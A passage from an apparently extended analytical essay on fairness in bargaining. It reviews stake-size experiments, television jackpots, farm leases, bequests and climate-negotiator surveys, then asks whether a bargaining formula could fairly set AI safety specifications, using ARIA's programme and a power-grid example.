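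## Do the findings hold for large sums and outside the laboratory?

Most of the bargainers described so far were students dividing a few dollars, and they may have insisted on fairness because it cost them little. Refusing 20% of $10 means giving up $2, but refusing 20% of $100,000 would mean giving up $20,000, and few people would pay that much to punish a stranger for greed.

For risk-neutral bargainers, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gain solutions give the same percentage split for 10 dollars as for 10 million, as long as the fallbacks grow in proportion. The Fehr–Schmidt formula also implies that someone who refuses 20% of a small sum will refuse 20% of a large one, because the value of the money and the dislike of being behind both grow in proportion to the sum. The economist Lester Telser argued instead in 1995 that people treat fairness like anything else they buy, so they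 will refuse fewer unfair offers as refusing gets more expensive.

### Large sums in Indonesia and India

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this at a university in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where a research budget went much further than in the United States. Pairs of students first divided 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50. In a second round, with new partners, one group divided 5,000 again, another 40,000 and a third 200,000, which was about three times what the average student spent in a month. A fourth group played both rounds for imaginary money. These are the results of the second round:

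| Sum (rupiah) | Pairs | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29 | 40% | 69% |
| 40,000 | 35 | 45% | 91% |
| 200,000 | 37 | 42% | 90% |
| 200,000, imaginary | 40 | 40% | 55% |

In Cameron's experiment, the average share offered hardly differed with the size of the sum. Responders accepted more often when the sum was larger, but some may have done so only because they got better offers. Allowing for the size of the offer, Cameron estimated that responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept when dividing 200,000 rupiah than when dividing 5,000. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test, and no significant difference when all three groups were tested together). One student turned down 41,000 rupiah, roughly a month's spending for him.

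It was hard to measure how often responders refused low offers because proposers made so few of them. In the group that divided 200,000 rupiah in the second round, nine of 37 proposers had offered less than 20% in the first round, but only three did so in the second. Responders playing for imaginary money refused much more often, even when the offers were equally good. They gave up nothing by refusing, so surveys that ask people whether they would turn down an unfair deal probably overstate how many would.

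Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, encouraged proposers to make low offers, which are otherwise scarce. They ran the game in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 rupees, a fifth of a day's wage, to 20,000 rupees, close to a year's income. Responders were less likely to refuse a given percentage when the sum was larger.

According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog post about the experiment, only one responder in 24 refused at the highest stakes, although proposers offered smaller percentages as the sum grew. One refusal in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, so it's safer to conclude that refusals become rare than that they disappear. At a smaller sum, about a month's income, more than a quarter refused, so some people were willing to give up substantial sums for fairness.

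The experiment in Indian villages nudged proposers toward lower offers, so it doesn't show whether they would choose lower offers on their own when more is at stake. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 comparisons with 3,233 participants. Offers at low and high stakes differed by 0.02 standard deviations in ultimatum games and by 0.14 in dictator games, where offers were smaller at higher stakes. If offers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, these differences are less than half a point and about three points.

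Proposers in ultimatum games may avoid low offers when the sum is large because they lose more if the offer is refused. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, suggest that this fear raises offers while the rising cost of generosity lowers them, which could explain why the studies they surveyed disagree. The larger effect of stakes in dictator games fits this explanation, since a dictator's offer can't be refused, but the difference between the two games isn't statistically significant.

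Raising the sum changes the share people offer very little, but it makes responders much more willing to accept a low share. When a lot of money is at stake, an accepted offer is therefore weaker evidence that the responder thinks it fair.

### Three strangers and a shrinking jackpot

People can still throw away large sums when nobody can make a final offer. *Standing United or Falling Divided?* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) studied *Divided*, a British television show that ran from 2009 to 2010. Three strangers built up a jackpot by answering quiz questions. The show then split it into three unequal shares, usually close to 60%, 30% and 10%, and all three contestants had to agree on who got which. They had 100 seconds, and each second cost them 1% of the original jackpot.

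The average jackpot was £33,512, about 83 times median weekly earnings in the United Kingdom. At first, 79% of contestants claimed the largest share. Only 9% of the 43 teams agreed immediately, and 19% never agreed and went home with nothing. On average, the teams lost about half of the jackpot.

The bargaining formulas don't determine who should get the 60%. Every contestant's fallback was zero, and the product of the three shares is the same whoever gets the largest. If the contestants could have drawn lots, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gain solutions would all have given them equal chances of each share.

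Contestants instead based the split on the quiz. The researchers used the recordings to work out who had argued for the right and wrong answers. Those who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares and won more money. Right answers mainly affected what people claimed at the start, while wrong answers affected who backed down later. Contestants who declared that they would not back down didn't earn more money by doing so, because the delay cancelled out any gain from a larger share.

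Van Dolder and colleagues conclude that fairness still matters when the incentives are large. Their evidence supports earned entitlement in particular, but it can't show whether people would have preferred an equal split, because the rules made one impossible. Contributions may also have worked partly as a focal point, because the contestants needed some reason to choose who would take the 10%. Van Dolder and colleagues suspect that an official tally of contributions would have made agreement easier.

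### Half the crop, whatever the soil

Equal splits are common in farm leases. Under a cropshare lease, a tenant farms the land and gives the landlord a fixed share of the harvest. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) examined 935 such leases from a 1995 survey in Illinois. In the north of the state, 95% divided the corn crop equally. In the south, where the soil is poorer on average, only 14% did, and most of the others gave the tenant three fifths or two thirds.

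Splitting a crop equally does not split the gain equally. Suppose an acre yields $400 of corn on one farm and $600 on another, and the tenant's labour and machinery cost $150 on both. Half the crop leaves the tenant with $50 on the first farm and $150 on the second for the same work. The landlord with the better land could probably find another tenant more easily, and the Nash solution would give that landlord more because of this better fallback. But leases within a single county usually specified the same share, even though the best farms could be nearly twice as productive as the worst.

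Other terms of the lease could in principle make up for this. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, checked the returns of more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994, allowing for differences in inputs, tenants' skill and risk. Tenants on better land kept a sizable part of the extra return. Burke points out that a landlord may sensibly accept this to avoid a long argument with somebody they will have to work with for years.

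A belief in equality doesn't explain why southern landlords gave tenants two thirds, even on soil as good as that of northern farms where tenants got half. Bargaining power has some influence, since tenants usually get a higher share on poorer land, where they would otherwise earn less. Young and Burke think the parties settle on simple fractions to avoid haggling, and that local custom then shapes what people expect and consider fair. Half is the most common convention, but people also accept others. Young and Burke cite John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1848 that landlords in much of Italy and France took half the crop, but those on the rich volcanic soil around Naples took two thirds.

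### Heirs

Parents who write a will don't have to bargain with anybody, so their choices are closer to those of the outside judges than to a negotiation, but with much more at stake. In a large American survey, most parents over 50 with wills planned to treat their children equally, but the share who planned to treat them unequally rose from 16% in 1995 to 35% in 2010, according to NBER's *Parents Increasingly Divide Bequests Unequally*.

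*Unequal Bequests* (Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso, 2015) reports that exceptions to equal division were most common in families with stepchildren and in families where parents had little or no contact with a genetic child. This suggests that the disagreement is often about which children have a full claim. Nearly 40% of the people in the survey who died between 1995 and 2012 left no will, so the bequest plans describe only some families.

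Equal bequests are the clearest support for equality outside the laboratory, but they leave a rich child and a poor child as far apart as before. If we count what the children already have as their fallbacks, the parents chose equal gains rather than equal division of the total.

### Halfway between two offers

Laboratory bargainers usually know how much there is to divide, but a car buyer rarely knows the lowest price the seller would accept. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete‐Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) examines sequences of offers in seven settings, including used cars, insurance claims, eBay, trade tariffs and rickshaw rides. In all seven, people favoured offers exactly halfway between the last two. For example, a seller who had asked for $200 and been offered $160 would often ask for $180 next.

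The working-paper version, *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021), reports that the other side was more likely to accept such an offer, even compared with one slightly better for them. The pattern held among professional dealers negotiating over cars worth about $8,000, so it isn't limited to people bargaining over small sums.

Splitting the difference between two offers can split the gain unequally. Suppose a seller asks for $100, a buyer offers $50, and they settle on $75. If the seller would have gone down to $70 and the buyer up to $95, the seller gains $5 and the buyer $20. Both sides can see the offers but not each other's gains, so they split the difference between the offers. The partly informed students in Roth and Malouf's chip experiment also divided equally what they could see.

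So people may be treated equally in this sense and still end up with very unequal results. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports a laboratory experiment in which outcomes were more unequal when one side didn't know the size of the sum, and most unequal when neither did.

### Volunteers, audiences and windfalls

Critics of laboratory bargaining also object that participants are volunteers, are anonymous, know somebody is studying them, and divide money nobody owned beforehand. The evidence on these objections is uneven.

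Volunteers may care more about fairness than other people, or more about money. The television contestants were a more varied group than students, aged 18 to 70, and their gender and education made no detectable difference to how they bargained. But the analysis included only 129 of them, too few to detect small differences, and the producers had picked them from people who auditioned. The landlords and car dealers are better evidence on this point because they were negotiating for a living.

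Henrich (2000) wrote that experimenters generally believed the size of the sum, anonymity, context and culture each had little or no effect in ultimatum games. Later work found that culture does have an effect, and that the size of the sum affects refusals. Anonymity clearly matters in some other games, as in the earlier experiments with dictators and poker chips, where people shared less equally when they were anonymous. The anonymous results aren't necessarily more realistic, though, because most people outside the laboratory know whom they are dealing with.

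The effect of being watched is harder to isolate. Van Dolder and colleagues note that contestants may worry about looking weak on television, but they may also worry that viewers will blame them for losing the jackpot, and there is no obvious reason to expect one concern to outweigh the other. Records of ordinary business deals avoid most of this problem, but they rarely show the worst terms each side would have accepted, so researchers usually can't tell how equally the two sides shared the gain.

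The windfall objection has the most support, because people share less of what they have earned. Larney and colleagues left out experiments with earned money so that entitlement wouldn't distort their estimates. Their finding that larger sums hardly change ultimatum offers therefore applies only to unearned money. The television jackpots were large and earned. A fuller test would let people earn a sum of that size and divide it however they liked, including equally.

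## Which fairness principles do climate negotiators support?

Climate talks involve far larger sums than a television jackpot, and no country has to accept a target it dislikes. The parties also argue openly about fairness. The 1992 UN climate convention commits them to "common but differentiated responsibilities" but doesn't specify how different those responsibilities should be. Since 2004, several groups of researchers have asked people involved in the talks which principles they support, and one group had them play games for money.

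### Four principles and two countries

Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, describe four principles that dominate the debate:

- Equal percentage cuts: every country reduces its current emissions by the same percentage. Economists also call this grandfathering.
- Equal emissions per person: every country gets an allowance in proportion to its population.
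- Polluter pays: a country with 10% of emissions pays 10% of the cost. One version counts current emissions, and others count everything since some past date.
- Ability to pay: a country with 10% of world income pays 10% of the cost.

Each of these principles resembles an idea from bargaining. Equal percentage cuts reduce every country's current emissions by the same fraction, just as proportional division reduces claims. They start from the status quo, which is also what countries fall back on if talks fail. Equal emissions per person is equal division among people rather than countries. Polluter pays is proportional division of a cost, based on how much each party contributed to the problem. Under ability to pay, every country gives up the same fraction of its income. That requires knowing how rich the parties already are, which the bargaining formulas leave out.

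Suppose countries A and B together emit 2,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and agree to cut this by 20%. Cutting a tonne costs $50 in either country, so the total cost is $20 billion. A country that emits more than its allowance can buy the difference from the other at $50 a tonne.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 400 million |
| Current emissions (million tonnes) | 1,200 | 800 |
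| Share of emissions since 1990 | 80% | 20% |
| National income | $6,000 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Pays under equal percentage cuts | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| Pays under polluter pays, current emissions | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| Pays under polluter pays, emissions since 1990 | $16 billion | $4 billion |
| Pays under ability to pay | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Pays under equal emissions per person | $44 billion | gains $24 billion |

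The first two rules give the same result here only because every tonne costs the same to cut. Under equal emissions per person, A's allowance is a fifth of the remaining 1,600 million tonnes, so A has to pay for 880 million tonnes, while B has 480 million tonnes to sell.

The Nash solution divides the cost very differently. Suppose the cuts prevent $20 billion of damage in A and $40 billion in B, and neither country would cut anything without a deal. An agreement is then worth $40 billion after costs, and the Nash solution gives each country half of that. A pays nothing and B pays the whole $20 billion, because B has more to lose if the talks fail. None of the four principles makes a country pay more for being vulnerable, since none of them depends on who benefits from the cuts. But they can require a country to pay more than it gains. Under equal emissions per person, A would pay $44 billion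 to avoid $20 billion of damage, so it would rather have no deal.

### What people in the talks endorse

In 2004, researchers emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 replied. Using their answers, Lange, Vogt and Ziegler (2006), in *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy*, report that polluter pays and a rule that makes allowances for poor countries were among the most widely accepted principles. Respondents from richer countries were less keen on polluter pays and ability to pay, as self-interest would predict. But they were more in favour of equal emissions per person in the long run, which would usually cost rich countries the most.

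Hjerpe, Löfgren and colleagues (2011) surveyed 480 people in person at the 2009 UN conference in Copenhagen for *Common ground for effort sharing*. The respondents included negotiators, other officials, campaigners, researchers and business representatives. Respondents rated eight possible grounds for asking a country to do more, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hjerpe and colleagues counted a 6 or 7 as support and a 1 or 2 as opposition.

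| A country should cut more according to its | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| emissions since 1990 | 46% | 12% |
| income per person | 45% | 7% |
| emissions since preindustrial times | 41% | 17% |
| obligation to converge on equal emissions per person | 40% | 9% |
| current emissions, keeping its share of the total | 36% | 20% |
| current emissions, with rich countries' share falling | 33% | 16% |
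| willingness to contribute | 25% | 31% |
| specific carbon needs, such as heating | 22% | 16% |

No principle had majority support, but very few respondents opposed ability to pay. The low support in the last row doesn't mean that respondents dismissed needs, since they were asked whether countries with greater needs should cut *more*. Hjerpe and colleagues acknowledge that respondents had little time and probably gave gut reactions. Only three delegates from North America answered, so we can learn little from the survey about the position of the United States, then one of the hardest countries to bring into an agreement.

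### Does support follow cost?

The 2004 survey also asked respondents how strongly they expected four parties to back each principle. Lange, Löschel and colleagues compared the answers with estimates of what each principle would cost those parties in 2020 if global emissions were 15% lower than without climate policy. Each cell gives the cost as a percentage of national income, then the share of respondents who expected strong support.

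| Principle | EU | Developing countries, including China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 0.064, 51% | 0.042, 29% | 0.047, 54% | 0.072, 61% |
| Polluter pays (current emissions) | 0.044, 78% | 0.055, 61% | 0.081, 43% | 0.062, 41% |
| Ability to pay | 0.056, 56% | 0.056, 66% | 0.056, 53% | 0.056, 30% |
| Equal emissions per person | 0.334, 40% | −0.423, 60% | 0.749, 31% | 0.687, 36% |

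Expected support from the EU and Russia falls steadily as the cost rises. In a statistical analysis that controlled for respondents' backgrounds, a higher cost was associated with significantly lower expected support from the EU, Russia and the United States, but not from the developing countries.

The American result is weaker than it seems because three of the principles would cost the United States almost the same, so the estimate mainly reflects the gap between those three and equal emissions per person. Among the three, respondents expected the most support for the most expensive principle and the least for the cheapest. Self-interest could still explain this if respondents were thinking of current incomes. Ability to pay looks cheap for the United States in 2020 only because developing countries are projected to grow quickly.

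These are also beliefs about what other people want. Only 5% of the respondents were American and 1% Russian, so the figures for those two countries mostly reflect how outsiders saw them. Outsiders tended to see more self-interest in a region's position than its own respondents did. Among EU respondents, 97% said that material self-interest played an important role in the developing countries' choice of principle, compared with 75% of respondents from developing countries. When the question was about the EU, 52% of EU respondents said so, compared with 71% of those from developing countries. The litigants in laboratory experiments showed a similar bias, but here the effect of belonging to a region was not significant in every statistical model.

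### Do negotiators care about equality themselves?

Negotiators might speak for their country's interests while caring about fairness in private. To test this, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2007), in *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations*, contacted 1,480 people who had been involved in climate policy, 116 of whom took part. In one task, participants chose repeatedly between $40 for each of two people and a split of $200 that favored the other person, such as $73.60 for themselves and $126.40 for the other. In the second task, they chose between keeping $200 while the other person got nothing and an equal payment to both, which rose in steps from nothing to $210 each.

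The point at which someone switches options determines their α and β, the weights the Fehr–Schmidt formula puts on being behind and being ahead. For example, a person who finds $80 each as good as keeping $200 and leaving the other person nothing has a β of 0.6, because 200 − 200β = 80. The participants' average β was 0.59 and their average α was 0.37, compared with 0.36 and 0.09 for students in a similar study. More than 60% of participants didn't mind being behind, so the average α comes from the minority who did.

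This comparison doesn't prove that negotiators are fairer than students. More than 60% of the students were studying economics or business, while only about 8% of participants in the negotiator sample had a degree in those subjects. The sums also meant less to a diplomat than to a student. The formula could explain the choices of only 62 participants in the first task and 76 in the second.

Home region made little difference. Participants from developing countries disliked inequality slightly more, but the difference was only weakly significant. In the published version, *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators* (2010), Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that national interests explain regional differences in climate policy better than differences in concern for equity do.

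The games are not enough to support that conclusion. When two people divide $200, an equal split is clearly $100 each. Countries, however, disagree about what should be equal, such as emissions per person, percentage cuts or sacrifice relative to income. Two delegates who dislike inequality equally could therefore sincerely support different principles.

Participants also predicted how a group of delegates from their own country would choose. Among the 37 who minded being ahead more than average, 38% expected the delegates to keep more than they themselves had kept, and 5% expected them to keep less. So some negotiators who care about equality don't expect their governments to act on it.

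### Combining several principles

Asking people to choose one principle may make them look more stubborn than they are. In *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021) asked delegates listed for the climate conferences in Cancún (2010) and Durban (2011) to divide 100 percentage points among seven rules and a category for their own suggestions. Of the 329 people in 112 countries whose answers they analysed, fewer than 3% gave all 100 points to one rule, and more than 80% gave some weight to at least half of the rules.

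| Delegates from | Equal per person | Equal percentage cuts | Ability to pay | Polluter pays, current | Polluter pays, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% | 7% | 16% | 20% | 13% |
| Other, mostly rich countries | 19% | 11% | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| Brazil, China and South Africa | 9% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| Small island states | 6% | 17% | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| Other developing countries | 10% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 25% |

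(Average weights. The remainder went to rules that count emissions by what people consume and to respondents' own suggestions.)

The weight countries gave to historical emissions closely followed their national interests. Developing countries weighted these emissions about twice as heavily as rich countries did. Brazil, China and South Africa, whose emissions were growing fast, gave less weight to current emissions than other developing countries did. The groups differed least on ability to pay.

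The weights in the column for equal emissions per person are harder to explain by self-interest. In the example of countries A and B, the rich country would pay about $22 billion under the EU delegates' average weights on these five rules (rescaled to add up to 100%), but only about $18 billion under those of the "other developing countries". This may be partly because emissions per person have grown in several developing countries and fallen in parts of the rich world, so developing countries have less to gain from the rule than they once did. That helps explain why they lost interest in it, but it is a weaker explanation of why Europeans gave it a fifth of the weight.

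Kesternich and colleagues interpret the spread of weights as a general willingness to make concessions. But assigning weights in a questionnaire doesn't commit respondents to anything, and the format may have encouraged them to spread the weights. The average weights for the seven rules were all between 10% and 19%, compared with 12.5% for each of the eight categories under an even spread.

### The arguments countries make now

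Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and explains why that target is fair. *From principles to practice* (2026) examines these explanations in countries' first pledges. The countries with the least historical responsibility and the least economic capacity relied most on principles that international environmental law supports. These countries also have the most to gain from principles based on responsibility and capacity.

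The pledges for 2035 have reopened the dispute. The UK, Canada and Switzerland have argued that warming would stay within 1.5°C if every country cut emissions at the rate these three plan. Changemakr Asia reports that critics, including the Canadian government's climate advisers, object that this ignores how much more people in rich countries have contributed to the problem. Judging countries by how fast they cut is close to the principle of equal percentage cuts.

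India released its pledge for 2031–2035 in March 2026. Mongabay India's commentary *Rethinking India's climate plan through equity, delivery and intent* (2026) defends it on the opposite ground, arguing that a single measure overlooks development needs, scarce climate finance and historical responsibility. The commentators do not speak for the government, but their argument favours India as clearly as the other argument favours Britain.

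According to *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025), the choice of fairness principle substantially affects countries' emissions allowances in the short run.

### Convictions and bargaining positions

Most people in the climate talks probably sincerely believe the general idea that richer countries should do more. Only 7% of respondents in Copenhagen opposed it, and delegates from rich countries gave it as much weight as other delegates did, although their own countries would pay. The evidence is limited because agreeing with an idea in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

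Support follows national interests more closely once a principle needs details, such as the date from which to count emissions. In Copenhagen, EU delegates were less willing than others to count emissions since preindustrial times. Lange, Löschel and colleagues estimate that the EU accounts for 22% of the world's carbon emissions between 1860 and 2020, but only 13% of those in 2020. A reasonable argument for a late starting date is that few people knew about the harm before 1990. A delegate could believe this sincerely and still have found it easier to believe because it suited their country's interests. The surveys can't distinguish such a belief from a tactic, and Lange, Löschel and colleagues don't claim that theirs can.

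The principles negotiators endorsed also poorly predicted what their governments agreed to. Willingness to contribute was the only principle that more negotiators in Copenhagen opposed than supported, yet the accord reached at the same conference relied on voluntary pledges, and so does the Paris Agreement. Governments could all accept voluntary pledges because these didn't require any of them to accept another country's idea of a fair share.

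## Would people accept as fair an AI safety specification set by a bargaining formula?

In the climate talks, people could agree on a general idea of fairness and still reject the number that followed from it. A safety specification for an AI system also needs numbers, such as the highest acceptable probability that one running a power grid causes a blackout. Stakeholders disagree about those numbers, and some researchers want a formula to merge the stakeholders' demands into one specification.

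People would probably accept the result if the formula gave everyone similar gains on a scale they all recognise. They would probably resist it if the stakes were visibly unequal, or if one side did well only because it could go ahead without the others. The evidence is indirect, since most of it comes from people dividing money.

### The proposal and what became of it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, runs a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other AI systems against a model of the world and a safety specification. Its October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million for research on governing such systems, including which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle "irreconcilable differences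 in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". One suggestion was to merge the stakeholders' lists of what a system must reach and must avoid into a single score for each possible course of events.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose the Nash solution as one way to define the ideal agreement, with a "non-cooperative baseline" as the outcome if the parties don't agree. An AI system would aim for the ideal agreement, but would use rules or simulated negotiations when finding it takes too many resources. The researchers argue that a fair agreement stops one party from imposing its views on the others.

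ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists six funded teams, one of which, led by Markus Brill, works on aggregating safety preferences. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from that project, uses rules that work out which options have society's consent, rather than a bargaining formula. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. One rule requires a minimum share of people to approve an option. Another gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size, so that a fifth of the voters can block an option if none of them approves of it and they all prefer more than four fifths of the options to it. A combined rule strengthens this veto when few people approve of an option, so that no option passes without the approval of at least half of the voters.

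Dong and colleagues tried these rules on existing data, including 319 cases in which people had judged four AI responses to an ethical question. In 50 cases, majority approval alone let through a response that a minority could have vetoed, and in 52 cases, the proportional veto alone let through one that fewer than half had approved. The combined rule let through neither kind. But they didn't ask anyone whether the rules were fair, and they left it to future work to test how plausible people find the explanations for a veto.

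The proportional veto also gives power to whoever writes the list of options. With four options, a fifth of the voters can't block the one they like least, because they prefer only three quarters of the list to it. If somebody adds two more options that these voters prefer to it, the share rises to five sixths and they can block it.

Meanwhile the programme has changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributed the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan from May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof and on cybersecurity, where stakeholders probably have less to bargain about because almost everyone wants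 software to be secure.

The 2026 plan still mentions bargaining solutions, although ARIA has already allocated all the money for that part. Ammann wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Experiments can help test whether a formula would achieve that.

### Three groups and a "best compromise"

The closest experiment so far, *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024), asked online workers in the United States to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described how three proposals would affect three groups of equal size. Depending on the question, the effects were measured in dollars off the cost of a medical visit, days of waiting, minutes of travel or years of life. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

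The main test used 18 problems in which the Nash product and the utilitarian sum favour different proposals. Every outcome in them was 1, 51 or 101. In the sample problem, the text gives the outcomes of proposal one as 51, 1 and 1, but a caption gives them as 1, 51 and 51. The discrepancy doesn't affect the winners:

| Proposal | Outcomes for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (text) | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
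| One (caption) | 1, 51, 51 | 103 | 2,601 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest sum, and proposal three has the largest Nash product. Moore and colleagues set the fallback at 1 in one footnote and 0 in another, but the result is the same with both values. With a fallback of 1, the product of the gains is 125,000 for proposal three and 0 for the others.

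Some participants saw charts. An area chart made the sum visible, and a three-dimensional volume chart did the same for the product.

| Charts | Chose the Nash proposal | Chose the largest sum | Chose the joint winner when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
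| both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |

Moore and colleagues conclude that people strongly prefer the Nash product to the sum. The sum clearly did badly. The charts don't seem to have steered people towards the Nash proposal, since support for it was highest with the chart designed to show the sum.

The case for the Nash product in particular is weaker. When every outcome is 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the Nash product can disagree in only one way, apart from ties. The sum favours 101 for two groups and 1 for the third, while the Nash product favours 51 for everybody. Equal division, equal gain and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also favour 51 for everybody, so participants who chose the Nash proposal were choosing all four at once. Equality also required little sacrifice, because the other two groups gave up 100 between them so that the third could gain 50. At that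 ratio, most pairs in the contract experiments also kept the equal deal.

The answers given without charts also suggest that participants weren't following the product. They chose the Nash proposal in 42% of cases where it also had the highest sum, compared with 54% where it was also the equal proposal. If they had been following the product, they should have chosen the Nash proposal at least as often in the first set of cases. However, the problems on which the product and sum agreed may have been harder.

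Moore and colleagues also used a second set of problems with outcomes from 1 to 101, where exact equality is rare, and report the same preference for the Nash product. They found that people preferred it to maximin as well. But they couldn't distinguish it from a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality, which picked the same proposal in every problem they checked.

The participants were also unusually good with numbers, since only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a test on reading charts. A "best compromise" is also not quite the same as a fair outcome. Moore and colleagues told language models doing the same task that several parties might have to accept slightly less to balance the group's desires. If the human participants were told this too, it would have nudged them towards equality.

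### Why this doesn't contradict the bargaining results

Roth and Malouf's bargainers moved away from the Nash solution once they could see that the other side's prize was worth more, whereas Moore's participants seem to favour it. The two results are compatible because Moore and colleagues did not test scale invariance, the axiom that bargainers violate most clearly. They measured all three groups' outcomes in the same visible unit and gave the groups the same fallback.

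A small change would test it. Suppose the first group uses a much cheaper clinic, so its savings are a tenth as large. Proposal two then saves the three groups $0.10, $101 and $101 per visit, and proposal three saves them $5.10, $51 and $51. Proposal three still has the higher Nash product, because every product has fallen by the same factor. But choosing it now means the other two groups give up $100 between them so that the first can gain $5. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's judges mostly kept equality when the ratio of losses to gains was five to one but not when it was eleven to one, so at twenty to one many people would probably switch to proposal two.

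The choice of formula also matters less often than the debate suggests. Moore and colleagues estimated that the Nash product and the sum give different answers on about 15% of the moral dilemmas in one large dataset and on about 1% or fewer in two others. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, the sum, the Nash product and maximin lead to the same outcome 90% of the time. These percentages depend heavily on how researchers turn opinions into numbers.

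### Setting a limit for a power grid

An invented example shows what the laboratory findings could mean for a specification. A power company and a town's residents have to set a limit $r$, from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (most permissive), for an AI system that would run the local grid. The company gains $10r$ million pounds a year from cheaper operation, and the residents gain $4(1-r)$ million from fewer outages. If they can't agree, nobody uses the system and neither side gains anything.

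The Nash solution maximises $10r \times 4(1-r)$, which gives $r = 0.5$. The table shows how this limit moves when the circumstances change but the grid and the system stay the same.

| Circumstances | Nash limit | Company gains | Residents gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.50 | £5.0m | £2.0m |
| Company could earn £6m without an agreement, residents nothing | 0.80 | £8.0m | £0.8m |
| Residents negotiate as two equal groups | 0.33 | £3.3m | £2.7m |
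| Weights by population (200 staff, 2 million residents) | 0.0001 | £1,000 | £4.0m |

The first difficulty is that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions ignore the scale of each side's payoffs. If outages mattered a tenth as much to the residents, so that they could gain at most £0.4 million, both solutions would still set the limit at 0.5. Bargainers who can compare payoffs do take scale into account, and most of Navarro and Veszteg's hen farmers divided earnings equally rather than hens. With the original stakes, people who saw the company's £5 million next to the residents' £2 million might well ask for equal gains, which would mean a limit of about 0.29. With the residents' smaller stake, though, equal gains would leave each side with less than £0.4 million, and few people would give up so much money for equality.

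A rule that ignores scale is attractive because any rule that compares the two stakes needs an exchange rate between outages and profits, which both sides have reason to dispute. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) points out that people can also sway a sum by reporting large numbers, but not the Nash product. The consent rules of Dong and colleagues avoid exchange rates by using only rankings and approvals. Like the Nash product, they therefore can't take account of one group having far more at stake.

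In the second row of the table, the fallback moves the limit from 0.5 to 0.8 and reduces the residents' gain by more than half, although Moore and colleagues don't regard the choice of fallback as a significant assumption. In experiments, a better fallback usually improved a bargainer's outcome by less than the Nash solution predicts, but people gave it more weight when the stronger side had earned its advantage. Residents might accept the company's advantage if it came from a grid that the company had built, but they would probably resent one that came from a gap in the law. Ammann mentions specifications that cap the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, and a do-nothing fallback would remove this particular advantage.

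Earned claims create a similar problem. Suppose the company has spent £30 million developing the system, or that its past negligence caused most of the outages. Neither fact changes the Nash limit, because both stay the same whether or not the two sides agree. Yet the quiz winners in Vienna got about 60% of the money based on a claim that no longer affected anybody's options. A designer could give the company extra weight for its investment, but spectators in different countries disagree about how much merit and luck should count, so no single weight is likely to seem fair everywhere.

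The residents' reasons also matter. Some might need steady power for a ventilator, while others hate resetting their clocks. A formula would treat the two groups alike if their utilities were the same, but Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents probably would not.

The last two rows are about who counts as a party. If the residents negotiate as two groups, the limit falls to a third. Weighting by population, as Moore and colleagues' version of the formula does, removes the incentive to split up, but it also gives a company with 200 staff almost no weight. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should settle such weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. The weights, which determine much of the result, would then come from a vote rather than the bargaining formula.

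### Where risk limits differ from money

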